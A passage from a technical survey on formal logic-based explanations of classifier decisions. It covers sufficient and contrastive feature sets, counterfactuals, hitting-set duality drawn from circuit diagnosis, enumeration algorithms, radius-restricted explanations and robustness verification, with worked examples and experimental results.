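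*A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) applies this account to classifiers with only yes-or-no features. Each possible input is a world, and the distance between two worlds is the number of features on which they differ. The paper uses a modal logic, a logic of necessity and possibility, in which [X]φ means that φ holds at every input that agrees with the actual one on the features in X. A set S of features is sufficient for the decision if [S]φ is true, where φ states that the input gets the predicted class. A set of features can alter the decision if a different class is possible when all other features stay the same.

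In their example, Alice is a woman who has a job and rents a flat in the city center. The classifier approves applicants who have a job and are either men or property owners, so it rejects her. The CXps are {gender} and {ownership}. The counterfactual "if Alice were a man or an owner, the classifier would approve her" is true, because the two closest worlds each differ from the actual one in one of these features, and the classifier approves her in both.

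Liu and Lorini prove that every CXp gives a true counterfactual, but not every true counterfactual gives a CXp. In the example network, "if all four inputs were 0, the class would be 0" is true, yet the four inputs together are not a CXp because changing three of them is enough to change the class.

Ignatiev and colleagues turn the closest-world account into an explanation by listing, joined with "or", every point that changes the class by changing as few features as possible. When inputs can only be 0 or 1, the example network has three such points: (0,0,0,1), (0,0,1,0) and (0,1,0,0). When inputs can be fractional, it has infinitely many, including (0.1,0,0,1) and (0.2,0,0,1), because closeness depends only on how many features change and not on how far each one moves.

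The list can also be impractically long when inputs are yes or no. For example, suppose a majority vote has 21 inputs, all "yes". Changing any 11 of them alters the result, so there are 352,716 closest points. A solver can find one of them quickly, and that single counterfactual can be short, but the complete explanation requires all of them. Rewriting the list as the shortest equivalent formula is another hard problem, which comes only after the list is complete.

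### Conjunctive counterfactual explanations

Ignatiev and colleagues propose a more modest form, the conjunctive counterfactual explanation or CFXp. It has three parts:

- the changed set γ, the inputs that take new values;
- the witness y, a point that agrees with the instance v outside γ and supplies the new values;
- the support δ, a set of inputs outside γ that must keep their original values.

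Together they must satisfy the condition that

for every x ∈ F: if xᵢ = yᵢ for all i ∈ γ and xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ δ, then κ(x) ≠ c.

All remaining inputs can take any value. A targeted CFXp replaces κ(x) ≠ c with κ(x) = q for the desired class q. The changed set must also be subset-minimal.

Their example is a function of three inputs that gives class 1 when (x1 AND x2) OR x3 is true. At (1,0,0) the class is 0, the only AXp is {2,3}, and the CXps are {2} and {3}. When x2 is set to 1, x1 must stay at 1 to guarantee class 1, but x3 can take any value. The first CFXp therefore has the changed set {2}, the witness (1,1,0) and the support {1}. The second has the changed set {3}, the witness (1,0,1) and an empty support, because x3 = 1 gives class 1 on its own.

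The closest-world explanation for the same decision is "x2 or x3". It can omit x1 because the closest worlds keep x1 at 1. The omission matters to someone about to act on the explanation, because the class stays at 0 if x1 falls to 0 while x2 rises to 1.

One of Amgoud and Cooper's impossibility results shows that it is not always possible to avoid the support by finding new values that guarantee the change on their own. An example is a function that gives class 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and class 0 otherwise. At (0,0), setting x1 to 1 changes the class only if x2 stays at 0, because setting both to 1 gives class 0 again. Any guarantee here must therefore include a value that stays the same.

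The changed sets of CFXps are exactly the CXps, so the new information lies in the witness and the support. This makes them easy to compute with existing tools:

1. Find a CXp and keep its witness.
2. If desired, move the witness further from the decision boundary by changing only inputs in the CXp.
3. Find an AXp for the witness and its new class. The members of this AXp outside the CXp form the support.

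The third step never needs to test the changed inputs, because every AXp of the witness contains all of them. If an AXp left out a changed input, that input could return to its original value and the network would still predict the new class. Fewer changes would then be enough to alter the original decision, so the CXp would not be minimal.

In the example network, the guarantee depends on which witness the solver returns. At (1,0,0,0), the class is 1 and the only CXp is {1}. When inputs can take fractional values, a solver may return the witness (0.75,0,0,0), where the weighted sum is exactly 1.5. Any increase in another input would restore class 1, so the support is {2,3,4} and the guarantee covers only the witness. If x1 is 0 instead, one of the other three inputs can take any value, and the support shrinks to two. The order in which the algorithm tests the inputs determines which two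 remain.

### Experiments on tree ensembles and ReLU networks

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 21 tabular data sets with 7 to 60 features, explaining 3,755 decisions on a laptop. For each data set they trained an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and a ReLU network with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons. They used a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies as many weighted logical constraints as possible, for the trees and a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver for the networks. Every run finished within the five-minute limit.

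| Average | Tree ensembles | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one AXp | 1.53 s | 0.24 s |
| Time for one CXp | 0.78 s | 0.06 s |
| Time for one CFXp | 2.10 s | 0.31 s |
| Changed inputs | 1.97 | 2.06 |
| Inputs in the support | 8.24 | 20.58 |
| Share of inputs left free | 58.3% | 17.4% |
| Share of CFXps that cover only the witness | 0.2% | 21.8% |

Closest-world explanations were computed only for the trees, whose thresholds divide each feature into finitely many intervals. The computation timed out on 428 of the 3,755 decisions. The average time per decision was about 52 seconds, with each timeout counted as 300 seconds. The completed explanations contained a median of 19 closest points and a maximum of 17,697.

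Changing a single input could alter more than half of the decisions, but the guarantees for neural networks were often narrow. About one in five covered nothing beyond the witness, and on two data sets the share was 71%. This was partly because 35% of the witnesses lay almost on the decision boundary. Moving the witnesses away from it raised the share of free inputs to 22.2% and cut the share of explanations that cover only the witness to 11.8%. The average time rose from 0.31 to 0.39 seconds, which seems a small increase. The share of free features for trees is inflated because it includes features that the model never uses. Among the features in use, 48.9% were free. On one data set the model used only one of 58 features, so nearly all the others were trivially free.

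CFXps generally compared well with common counterfactual tools, each of which returns a single point with a different class. The closest competitor was DiCE, which here used random sampling and then reduced the number of changes. The CFXp changed no more features than DiCE in 87% of cases on trees and 80% on networks. DiCE was faster on trees, at 0.48 seconds. It also changed fewer features on a network for classifying DNA sequences, averaging 4.2 against 6.1 for the CFXp. This is possible because a CFXp is only subset-minimal, so a different, smaller set of changes may exist. A method by Wachter and colleagues changed about 20 features on average, but counting changed features is an unfair test of it because it minimizes the total distance moved.

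One can also add a guarantee to a point from DiCE by computing an AXp for it. The AXp left about as many inputs free as a CFXp did. But in 22.6% of cases on trees and 9.2% on networks, it omitted at least one feature that DiCE had changed. DiCE's change to such a feature was unnecessary, because the feature could have kept its original value.

### Using the result to change an outcome

An auditor may need only the CXp. Liu and Lorini define a decision as biased if changing protected features alone, such as gender, could alter it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when some CXp consists entirely of protected features. Alice's rejection is biased in this sense, and the auditor can establish this even though Alice cannot act on that CXp.

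Alice needs more than a list of features. If she can keep everything else as it is, a targeted CXp with its witness gives her one change that works. If she wants to compare all the smallest changes, she needs the closest-world list, provided it is short enough to compute and read. If her circumstances are likely to change in the meantime, the CFXp is the most useful. From it she would learn that she should buy a home and keep her job, and that moving out of the city center does no harm.

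None of these forms shows that a change is feasible. Formally, {gender} and {ownership} are equally good CXps. If the user supplies limits, the algorithm can enforce some of them by keeping unchangeable features fixed from the start and by giving age a domain that begins at the applicant's current age. The first call may then prove that no permitted change alters the decision. An applicant who cannot change the outcome is better off knowing it, although Amgoud and Cooper count this possibility as a difficulty for counterfactual methods.

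Limiting each feature separately still allows unrealistic combinations, such as a high income with no hours worked. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) raises this objection to contrastive explanations and instead uses the nearest training example with a different label. That example is a real case, but it may differ from the instance in more ways than are needed to change the decision. The model may also misclassify it, so one should check that its predicted class is different. Even if another applicant has a certain combination of income, debt and savings, that is no evidence that this applicant can reach it.

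## Listing every explanation with hitting sets

The algorithms for AXps and CXps return one explanation per run, which depends on the order in which they test the inputs. One valid explanation may be enough for a rejected applicant. But an auditor who asks whether any explanation of the rejection involves gender needs the whole list, as does anyone who wants to know whether an explanation is the only one. Testing every subset of just 30 inputs would take more than a billion tests. Faster methods are possible because the complete list of either AXps or CXps determines the complete list of the other. Researchers worked out this connection in the 1980s to find broken parts in machines.

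### Diagnosing a faulty circuit

Model-based diagnosis starts from a description of how a device should behave and an observation that contradicts it. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) gave it a general logical form. If the observation contradicts the assumption that every component works normally, a diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would remove the contradiction.

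His example is a full adder, a circuit that adds three binary digits and outputs a sum digit and a carry digit. Its five gates are two exclusive-or gates (X1 and X2), two AND gates (A1 and A2) and an OR gate (O1). An exclusive-or gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. X1 takes the first two digits, and X2 takes the output of X1 and the third digit to give the sum. A1 takes the first two digits, A2 takes the output of X1 and the third digit, and O1 takes the outputs of A1 and A2 to give the carry.

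The inputs are 1, 0 and 1, so the sum digit should be 0 and the carry 1, but the circuit outputs a sum of 1 and a carry of 0. If X1 and X2 both worked, X1 would output 1 and X2 would output 0, so at least one of them is broken. Reiter, following de Kleer, uses "conflict" to mean a set of components that cannot all be working, such as {X1,X2}. The wrong carry gives a second conflict, {X1,A2,O1}. If these three worked, X1 and A2 would each output 1, so O1 would output a carry of 1 whatever A1 did.

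Every diagnosis must contain at least one component from each conflict, because the components of a conflict cannot all be working. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them, and it is minimal if removing any member would make it miss one of those sets. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts. For the adder, the diagnoses are {X1}, {X2,A2} and {X2,O1}.

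His algorithm grows a tree of partial diagnoses and calls a theorem prover when it needs another conflict, so it does not need the conflicts in advance. Here the first call returns {X1,X2}, and the tree branches. On the first branch, the prover shows that a fault in X1 alone is consistent with everything, so {X1} is a diagnosis. On the second, a fault in X2 alone still leaves the conflict {X1,A2,O1}, so the algorithm adds A2 and O1 in turn and obtains {X2,A2} and {X2,O1}. It skips {X2,X1} because {X1} is already a diagnosis. The search takes five calls. The tree grows level by level, so smaller diagnoses come first and the user can stop at a chosen size.

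de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, arrived at the same characterization independently. Their program updates its list of diagnoses as each conflict arrives. In their example, three multipliers (M1 to M3) feed two adders (A1 and A2), and one output is 10 when it should be 12. The first conflict, {A1,M1,M2}, gives the diagnoses {A1}, {M1} and {M2}. The other output is correct but still produces a conflict, {A1,A2,M1,M3}, because if those four parts worked, the faulty 10 would imply that the second output was 10 as well. {A1} and {M1} already meet this conflict and stay on the list. {M2} does not, so the program extends it to {M2,A2} and {M2,M3}.

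Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson (1989), in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*, showed that Reiter's published algorithm could lose diagnoses if the prover returned conflicts that were not minimal. Suppose the conflicts are {a,b}, {b,c}, {a,c}, {b,d} and {b}. If the prover returns {b} late, the algorithm cuts the branch that started with a, since {b} makes the conflict {a,b} redundant. But the set {a,b} is also a minimal hitting set, and the algorithm has already closed the other branch leading to it as a duplicate, so this diagnosis is lost. The corrected version stores a set that two branches reach as one node with two parents, so cutting one branch leaves the node in place. This type of error is still relevant, and it is hard to notice because an incomplete list looks like a complete one. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, cites recent work that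 found bugs in publicly available explainers.

### From broken parts to inputs

In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev and colleagues applied this theory to classifiers. They replaced the assumption that a component works with the assumption that an input keeps its original value, and added the requirement that the network predict a different class. This requirement contradicts the assumptions when every input keeps its value, because the network then predicts the original class.

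The translation uses the theory of inconsistent formulas, which distinguishes hard statements, which must hold, from soft statements that a program may drop. The hard statements are the encoding of the network, the domains and the requirement that the predicted class change. The soft statements are x₁ = v₁, x₂ = v₂ and so on. A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is a minimal set of soft statements that contradicts the hard ones. A minimal correction subset (MCS) is a minimal set of soft statements whose removal makes the rest consistent.

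| Diagnosis | Inconsistent formulas | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| the component works | soft statement | the input keeps its value |
| description and observation | hard statements | network, domains and a different class |
| minimal conflict | MUS | AXp |
| diagnosis | MCS | CXp |

In the example network at (1,1,1,1), a different class requires 2x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 ≤ 1.5. The statement x1 = 1 contradicts this inequality on its own, so {1} is an AXp. Dropping the statements for inputs 1, 2 and 3 leaves only x4 = 1, which is compatible with the inequality, and dropping fewer is not enough, so {1,2,3} is a CXp.

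The analogy is limited because diagnoses, unlike CXps, are competing hypotheses about which parts are broken. De Kleer and Williams devote the second half of their paper to choosing the measurement that best narrows down the diagnoses. No further measurement would shorten the list of three CXps for the example network, because all three are correct at once.

### Why each list determines the other

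An altering set is any set of inputs that can alter the decision, so the CXps are the minimal altering sets. The proof relies on the fact that a set S is sufficient exactly when it shares an input with every altering set.

Suppose S shares no input with some altering set Y. Some point x differs from the instance only inside Y and has a different class. Since S lies outside Y, x agrees with the instance on S, so S does not guarantee the decision.

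Conversely, suppose S is not sufficient. Then some point x agrees with the instance on S but has a different class. The inputs on which x differs from the instance form an altering set, and none of them is in S.

Every altering set contains a CXp, so a set that shares a feature with every CXp also shares one with every altering set. The sufficient sets are therefore the hitting sets of the CXps. The AXps are the minimal sufficient sets, so they are the minimal hitting sets of the CXps.

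The CXps are likewise the minimal hitting sets of the AXps. By the first half of the argument, every altering set meets every sufficient set. Conversely, if Y is not an altering set, no change inside Y affects the class, so the inputs outside Y form a sufficient set that Y does not meet. The altering sets are therefore exactly the sets that meet every sufficient set, or equivalently every AXp, since each sufficient set contains an AXp.

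In the example network, the CXps are {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} and {1,3,4}. Input 1 is in all three, so {1} is a hitting set. A hitting set without input 1 needs two of the inputs 2, 3 and 4, because each of these is missing from one CXp. This gives the other three AXps, {2,3}, {2,4} and {3,4}. In the other direction, a set that hits all four AXps must contain input 1 and at least two of the other inputs, and the minimal sets of this kind are the three CXps.

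The proof doesn't depend on weights or layers. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) applies the result to finite automata, simple machines that read a word letter by letter and accept or reject it. One of the paper's automata rejects the word "accc". If each letter may change to any other single letter, the CXps are the sets of positions {1} and {2,4}, since the automaton accepts "bccc" and "abcd". The AXps are the minimal hitting sets of these CXps, {1,2} and {1,4}.

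An input that forms a CXp on its own, as position 1 does, must belong to every AXp, which makes it a necessary characteristic in Darwiche and Hirth's sense. By the same argument, an input that forms an AXp on its own, as input 1 does in the example network, belongs to every CXp. More generally, an input appears in at least one AXp exactly when it appears in at least one CXp.

### The enumeration loop

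One way to list all AXps is to find every CXp first and then compute the minimal hitting sets, but this may produce no AXp for a very long time. Ignatiev and colleagues adapted a method that searches for both kinds together. It starts with two empty lists and repeats these steps:

1. Propose a smallest set S that meets every known CXp and contains no known AXp. If there is none, stop.
2. Ask the verifier whether S is sufficient.
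3. If it is, record S as an AXp.
4. If it is not, keep S fixed, extract a CXp from the remaining inputs and record it.

In step 3, S needs no further shrinking. A sufficient proper subset of S would meet every CXp and, like S, contain no known AXp, so the loop would have proposed it instead. In step 4, the CXp must be new, because S meets every known CXp but shares no input with this one. Each round therefore adds an explanation to one of the lists, so the loop eventually stops.

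Both lists are complete when no proposals remain. A missing AXp would still be available as a proposal, because it would meet every CXp and contain no other AXp. If a CXp Y were missing, the set of all inputs outside Y would be available. That set is not sufficient, so it contains no AXp, and it meets every known CXp because no CXp lies inside another.

On the example network, the loop can run as follows:

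| Proposal | Lowest weighted sum − 1.5 | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| {} | −1.5 | CXp {1,2,3} |
| {1} | 0.5 | AXp {1} |
| {2} | −0.5 | CXp {1,3,4} |
| {3} | −0.5 | CXp {1,2,4} |
| {2,3} | 0.5 | AXp {2,3} |
| {2,4} | 0.5 | AXp {2,4} |
| {3,4} | 0.5 | AXp {3,4} |
| none left | | both lists complete |

After the last AXp, a new proposal would have to leave out input 1 and contain at most one of inputs 2, 3 and 4. Every such set misses one of the CXps.

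The number of proposals is always the number of AXps plus the number of CXps, but extracting each CXp takes additional verifier calls. If the program tests one input at a time, this run needs 17 calls, seven for the proposals and ten for the three extractions. Testing all 16 subsets would have taken 16 calls. The loop is worthwhile only when there are far fewer explanations than subsets, which is common with more inputs. The loop also repeats checks. The extractions have already proved {2,3}, {2,4} and {3,4} sufficient by the time the loop proposes them, and the 17 calls concern only 11 different sets. Reiter's advice to store intermediate results for reuse applies here too.

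The first AXp that the loop finds is always minimum-size, because the loop would have proposed any smaller sufficient set earlier. The loop is therefore another way to solve the harder problem of finding a minimum-size explanation. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, but that optimization solvers can handle it in practice. Computing CXps and then a smallest hitting set is often faster than searching for a minimum-size AXp directly.

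A variant based on an algorithm called MARCO accepts any proposal, not just a smallest one. *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (2021) uses a solver for true-or-false formulas to generate each proposal. If the proposal is sufficient, the program shrinks it to an AXp, and if not, it extracts a CXp. Each proposal takes less computation because the solver does not have to minimize anything, but each AXp takes extra calls, and the explanations no longer arrive in order of size. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, used a similar method on decision lists, which are ordered series of if-then rules. Finding even one AXp for such a list is NP-hard, yet they report that listing all explanations was usually feasible for lists of the size used in practice.

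### The 2020 experiments

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the loop on tree ensembles rather than neural networks. They trained XGBoost models with 50 trees per class, each of depth 3, on six public data sets. Using more trees or deeper ones did not make the models significantly more accurate. The program then listed every AXp and every CXp for each of 17,811 decisions, using a MaxSAT solver to make the proposals and the SMT solver Z3 to verify them.

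| Data set | Decisions | AXps per decision | CXps per decision | Verifier calls per decision | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5,579 | 9.4 | 11.9 | 88.4 | 1.4 |
| Lending (bad loans) | 4,414 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 15.8 | 0.1 |
| Recidivism (released prisoners) | 3,696 | 16.4 | 21.1 | 157.4 | 1.0 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 778 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 27.3 | 0.1 |
| German (credit risk) | 1,000 | 59.2 | 66.8 | 748.2 | 16.9 |
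| Spambase (spam) | 2,344 | 8.1 | 10.6 | 75.2 | 2.9 |

On average, each explanation took roughly four to six verifier calls. The effort needed for a complete list therefore depended mainly on how many explanations a decision had, and this varied widely. The most calls needed for one decision was 7,829, and the longest time was 193 seconds. Ignatiev and colleagues describe average times of a fraction of a second to a couple of seconds, which fits every data set except German.

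CXps outnumbered AXps on all six data sets but were smaller, averaging 1.4 to 3.6 features depending on the data set. Many contained a single feature. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that users may prefer CXps because they are smaller.

These good results are for small models with few features. Ignatiev and colleagues had to cut the spam data to ten words per email to keep the computation manageable. Listing every explanation is likely to be much harder for neural networks, since computing even one AXp for a digit image was slow in the 2018 experiments. Marques-Silva's 2026 overview reports no observable improvement since then in computing AXps for neural networks when the free inputs may take any value.

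### CXps and SHAP scores on images

In a separate experiment, Ignatiev and colleagues listed only CXps, smallest first, for two XGBoost models. One model classified handwritten digits as real or produced by an image generator, and the other classified digits as 3 or 5. For each of 100 random images per model, the researchers compared all the pixels in the 100 smallest CXps with an equal number of the pixels that SHAP scored highest.

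For the real-or-fake model, the CXps covered 60 pixels on average and included 40% of SHAP's top pixels. For the 3-or-5 model, they covered 38 pixels and included 60%. Random choices among all 784 pixels would overlap by about 8% and 5%, respectively. The 5% baseline is too low, because a pixel that the 3-or-5 model never uses cannot appear in a CXp. That model's fifty trees of depth 3 have at most 350 splits, so random choices among the pixels it uses would overlap by at least 11%. The observed 60% is still well above that.

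The CXps also helped explain why SHAP gave high scores to some pixels at the edges of the images, where digits rarely reach. Many of these pixels were CXps on their own, so changing just one of them could change the prediction from "real" to "fake". The image generator sometimes leaves gray pixels at the edge, and the model had learned to treat them as a sign of a fake.

At least 40% of SHAP's top pixels were missing from the smallest CXps, so SHAP's scores are not a substitute for CXps even though the two agree on average.

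### Stopping before the list is complete

Each AXp or CXp the loop records is correct because the verifier has proved it. An interrupted run can show that gender appears in an explanation, but if gender has not appeared yet, it could still appear in one the loop has not found.

If the loop proposes sets in order of size, an incomplete run still finds every AXp below a certain size. When the loop first proposes a set with k members, it has already found every AXp with fewer than k, because it would have proposed any missing one earlier. In the example network, the proposal {2,3} shows that {1} is the only AXp with one member. Similarly, a program that lists CXps from smallest to largest finds all the single-input CXps first, so even if it stops there, it has found exactly the inputs that every AXp contains.

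A hitting set of an incomplete list of CXps may not be an AXp. For example, after the loop has found the CXps {1,2,3} and {1,3,4}, {3} hits both but is not sufficient. An incomplete list reliably gives only a lower bound, because the smallest AXp must be at least as large as the smallest hitting set of the known CXps. Any AXp returned by the deletion algorithm gives an upper bound, since the smallest AXp cannot be larger. If the two bounds are equal, that AXp has minimum size and the search for a smaller one can end.

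If the verifier times out on a proposed set, the loop can put that set aside and continue, but the final list is then not proven to be complete. A later AXp that contains the untested set may also not be minimal.

Marques-Silva describes methods that directly decide whether a given feature appears in any AXp, so an auditor who cares about only one feature does not need the full list. For random forests, which classify by combining the votes of many decision trees, repeatedly refining a simplified version of the problem is orders of magnitude faster than encoding the whole problem at once. Deciding whether a feature appears in any AXp is still harder than checking whether a single set of features is sufficient, because it involves all possible AXps.

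### When one list is short and the other is long

The two lists contain the same information, but they can have very different lengths. Suppose a network has 40 inputs in 20 pairs and gives class 1 when every pair contains at least one 1. If all inputs are 1, each pair is a CXp, so there are 20 CXps. An AXp takes one input from each pair, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, AXps. If the network instead gives class 1 when at least one pair contains two 1s, the same input has 20 AXps and 1,048,576 CXps.

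For decision trees, CXps are easier to list than AXps. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows how to compute all of them in polynomial time when features are binary. A decision changes only if the input reaches a leaf with a different class. For each such leaf, the algorithm records the features that would have to change for the instance to reach it. The CXps are the inclusion-minimal sets among these, so there are never more CXps than leaves. The AXps are the hitting sets of the CXps, and their number can grow exponentially. Neural networks have no leaves to list, so this method doesn't apply to them.

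For naive Bayes classifiers, which combine the evidence from each feature separately, Marques-Silva cites a method that lists AXps with polynomial delay, meaning that the time to find each new AXp is bounded by a polynomial. The method can therefore produce a partial list quickly, but a full list can still take a long time if there are many AXps.

If there are fewer CXps than AXps, a program can find the CXps without listing the AXps. It finds one CXp, then adds a constraint that at least one of that CXp's inputs must keep its original value. It repeats this for each new CXp until the solver proves that no point allowed by the constraints gets a different class. In the first version of the paired network, this produces 20 CXps, which also describe the million AXps compactly, because each AXp consists of one input from each pair.

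Ignatiev and colleagues knew of no comparable way to list AXps directly, so a complete list of AXps can take a lot of computation even when it is short. In the second version of the paired network, the loop finds all 20 AXps within 821 proposals, because 40 inputs have only 821 subsets with at most two members. It must keep running to rule out a twenty-first AXp, and by the time it does, it has recorded all 1,048,576 CXps.

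## Limiting how far inputs may change

Listing explanations takes many verifier calls, and each call is hard if the free inputs can take any value in their domains. Most tools that explain larger neural networks therefore let each free input move only a limited distance, called the radius, from its original value. The smaller region makes each call easier but also changes which sets of inputs count as explanations.

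### Explanations within a radius

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, add a radius ε to the definitions of both kinds of explanation. A set S is sufficient within radius ε when

for every x ∈ F with ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ S, then κ(x) = c.

A distance-restricted AXp is a subset-minimal set of this kind. Likewise, a set Y can alter the decision within radius ε when

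there is an x ∈ F with ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε, xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∉ Y, and κ(x) ≠ c,

and a distance-restricted CXp is a subset-minimal set with that property.

The distance ‖x − v‖ between the two points can be measured in several ways. Most of the tools below use the l∞ distance, the largest change in any single input, so every free input may move by up to ε at the same time. The l1 distance adds up all the changes, and the l0 distance counts how many inputs change. Unrestricted explanations are the special case in which the distance is l0 and the radius is the total number of inputs, because every point then lies within the radius.

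The restriction makes a large difference when inputs have no natural limits. Huang and Marques-Silva use a function of three real-valued inputs that gives class 1 when x1 lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x1 is at least x2 + x3. At (1,1,1), the only unrestricted AXp contains all three inputs, since each can change the class on its own if it moves far enough. If the changes may add up to at most 1, the only AXp contains just x1. With x1 held at 1, x2 + x3 cannot exceed 3, which is below the limit of 4.

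Suppose each input of the example network ranges over [0,1] and can move by at most ε from its value at (1,1,1,1). In the worst case, every free input falls by ε, which lowers the weighted sum from 5 by ε times the total weight of the free inputs. The class changes when the sum reaches 1.5, so a set of fixed inputs is sufficient exactly when ε times the free weight is below 3.5.

| Radius ε | AXps | CXps |
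|---|---|---|
| below 0.7 | the empty set | none |
| 0.7 to just below 0.875 | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | {1,2,3,4} |
| 0.875 to 1 | {1}, {2,3}, {2,4}, {3,4} | {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,3,4} |

If all inputs are free, the free weight is 5, so the class first changes at ε = 3.5/5 = 0.7. Holding only input 2, 3 or 4 fixed leaves a free weight of 4, which raises the threshold to 3.5/4 = 0.875. Holding input 1 fixed, or two of the others, leaves a free weight of 3, which is never enough to change the class because no input can fall by more than 1.

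An explanation is therefore incomplete without its radius. The set {2} is a correct AXp at ε = 0.8, but a reader who did not know the radius would conclude that x2 = 1 guarantees class 1, although (0,1,0,0) has class 0. The domains and the distance measure matter too. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, an l∞ radius below 1 permits no change, so the empty set is sufficient. With fractional inputs and the l1 distance, the empty set is sufficient at radii below 2.5, and from 2.5 onwards the AXps are the same four as in the unrestricted case.

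A set of inputs that is sufficient at one radius is also sufficient at any smaller radius, because the larger region contains every point of the smaller one. An unrestricted AXp is therefore sufficient at every radius, though it may contain inputs that are unnecessary at a small radius. For example, {2,3} is sufficient at ε = 0.8 but not minimal.

The number of AXps can rise or fall as the radius grows. Huang and Marques-Silva state that it never falls, but an example in their paper contradicts this. A function of two inputs has class 1 at (1,1) and class 0 at (0.5,0.5), (0,1) and (1,0). Within an l∞ radius of 0.5 of (1,1), both inputs must change to change the class, so {1} and {2} are both AXps. At a radius of 1, changing either input alone can change the class, so the only AXp is {1,2}.

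### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a point that is close to a given point but classified differently, such as a picture with changes too slight for a person to notice. A set of inputs can alter the decision within the radius exactly when some adversarial example within the radius changes only inputs in that set.

A distance-restricted CXp is therefore the set of inputs changed by some adversarial example, provided that no adversarial example within the radius changes only part of that set. In the example network at ε = 0.8, the point (0.25,0.25,0.25,0.25) has class 0. Every class-0 point within the radius moves all four inputs away from 1, so the four inputs together are the CXp. At ε = 0.9, the same point is still an adversarial example, but the four inputs are no longer a CXp because (0.1,0.1,0.1,1) also has class 0 and changes only three of them.

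If distance is the number of changed inputs, a minimum-size CXp with its new values is a nearest adversarial example. In the example network, the nearest ones change three inputs. By the l∞ distance, the nearest adversarial example is (0.3,0.3,0.3,0.3), which is only 0.7 away but changes every input. A program that minimizes the l∞ distance may change far more inputs than necessary, so it is a poor substitute for one that computes CXps.

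### Duality at a fixed radius

AXps and CXps are still each other's minimal hitting sets when both use the same radius. The proof for unrestricted explanations only compares points that agree or disagree with the instance on certain inputs, so it still holds when these points must lie within the radius. The enumeration loop can therefore list distance-restricted explanations once its verifier calls include the radius. At ε = 0.8, the minimal hitting sets of the single CXp {1,2,3,4} are the four single inputs. Below ε = 0.7 there are no CXps, so the empty set is the only AXp.

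The relation does not hold across different radii. For example, {2} is an AXp at radius 0.8 but shares no input with {1,3,4}, a CXp at radius 0.9. An auditor who collects AXps from one run and CXps from another can use one list to check or complete the other only if both runs used the same radius.

In 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva published a separate duality between global explanations and counterexamples, neither of which depends on a particular instance. A global explanation of class 1 is a minimal combination of input values that guarantees class 1, while a counterexample here is a minimal combination that guarantees a different class. The counterexamples are exactly the minimal combinations that contradict every global explanation on at least one input, and vice versa.

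When inputs are 0 or 1, the global explanations of class 1 in the example network are x1 = 1 and the three pairs x2 = x3 = 1, x2 = x4 = 1 and x3 = x4 = 1. The counterexamples are x1 = x2 = x3 = 0, x1 = x2 = x4 = 0 and x1 = x3 = x4 = 0. The pair x2 = x3 = 1 contradicts the first two counterexamples at x2 and the last one at x3. Both lists are the same for every instance of class 1, but the CXps depend on the instance. At (1,0,0,1), the only CXp is {1}. Huang and Marques-Silva consider the 2019 result hard to apply to explanations of single decisions, and their distance-restricted definitions provide a link that applies to such explanations.

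### Replacing the exact solver with a robustness verifier

Many programs can prove local robustness, which means that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of an input. Proving that a set is sufficient within a radius is almost the same task, but with some inputs fixed, which a verifier can handle by giving those inputs a range of zero width. The deletion algorithm can therefore call a robustness verifier instead of an exact solver for the unrestricted problem, so progress in verification also speeds up explanation.

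Huang and Marques-Silva tried this with the verifier Marabou on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, while earlier methods could explain networks with about 20 ReLUs. They used radii of 0.05 and 0.1 and allowed up to 4,800 seconds per call to the verifier. The larger radius took longer. Each explanation needed only five calls because the networks have only five inputs. Explaining larger networks is therefore feasible, but they did not test the hundreds of calls that an image can require.

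Many current verifiers use branch and bound. The verifier encloses each ReLU that could be either on or off between straight lines, then uses the lines to compute a lower bound on the margin, the gap between the output for the predicted class and the highest rival output. If the bound is above 0, the class cannot change. Otherwise the verifier searches for an adversarial example. If it finds none, it picks one ReLU and examines the "on" and "off" cases separately, which gives tighter bounds in each. Repeated splitting can produce exponentially many cases, so the verifier stops without an answer if it reaches a time limit.

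Bounds can fail to prove something that is true. Suppose a network subtracts one hidden neuron from an identical one, and both range from 0 to 1. The difference is always 0, but a method that tracks only the range of each neuron can only bound it between −1 and 1. Linear bounds relate each neuron to the network's inputs and avoid many such errors, but the remaining errors build up from layer to layer.

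As with timeouts, the guarantee still holds despite these failures, but the resulting set may not be minimal. On a large network, where many proofs fail, the set can be much larger than necessary.

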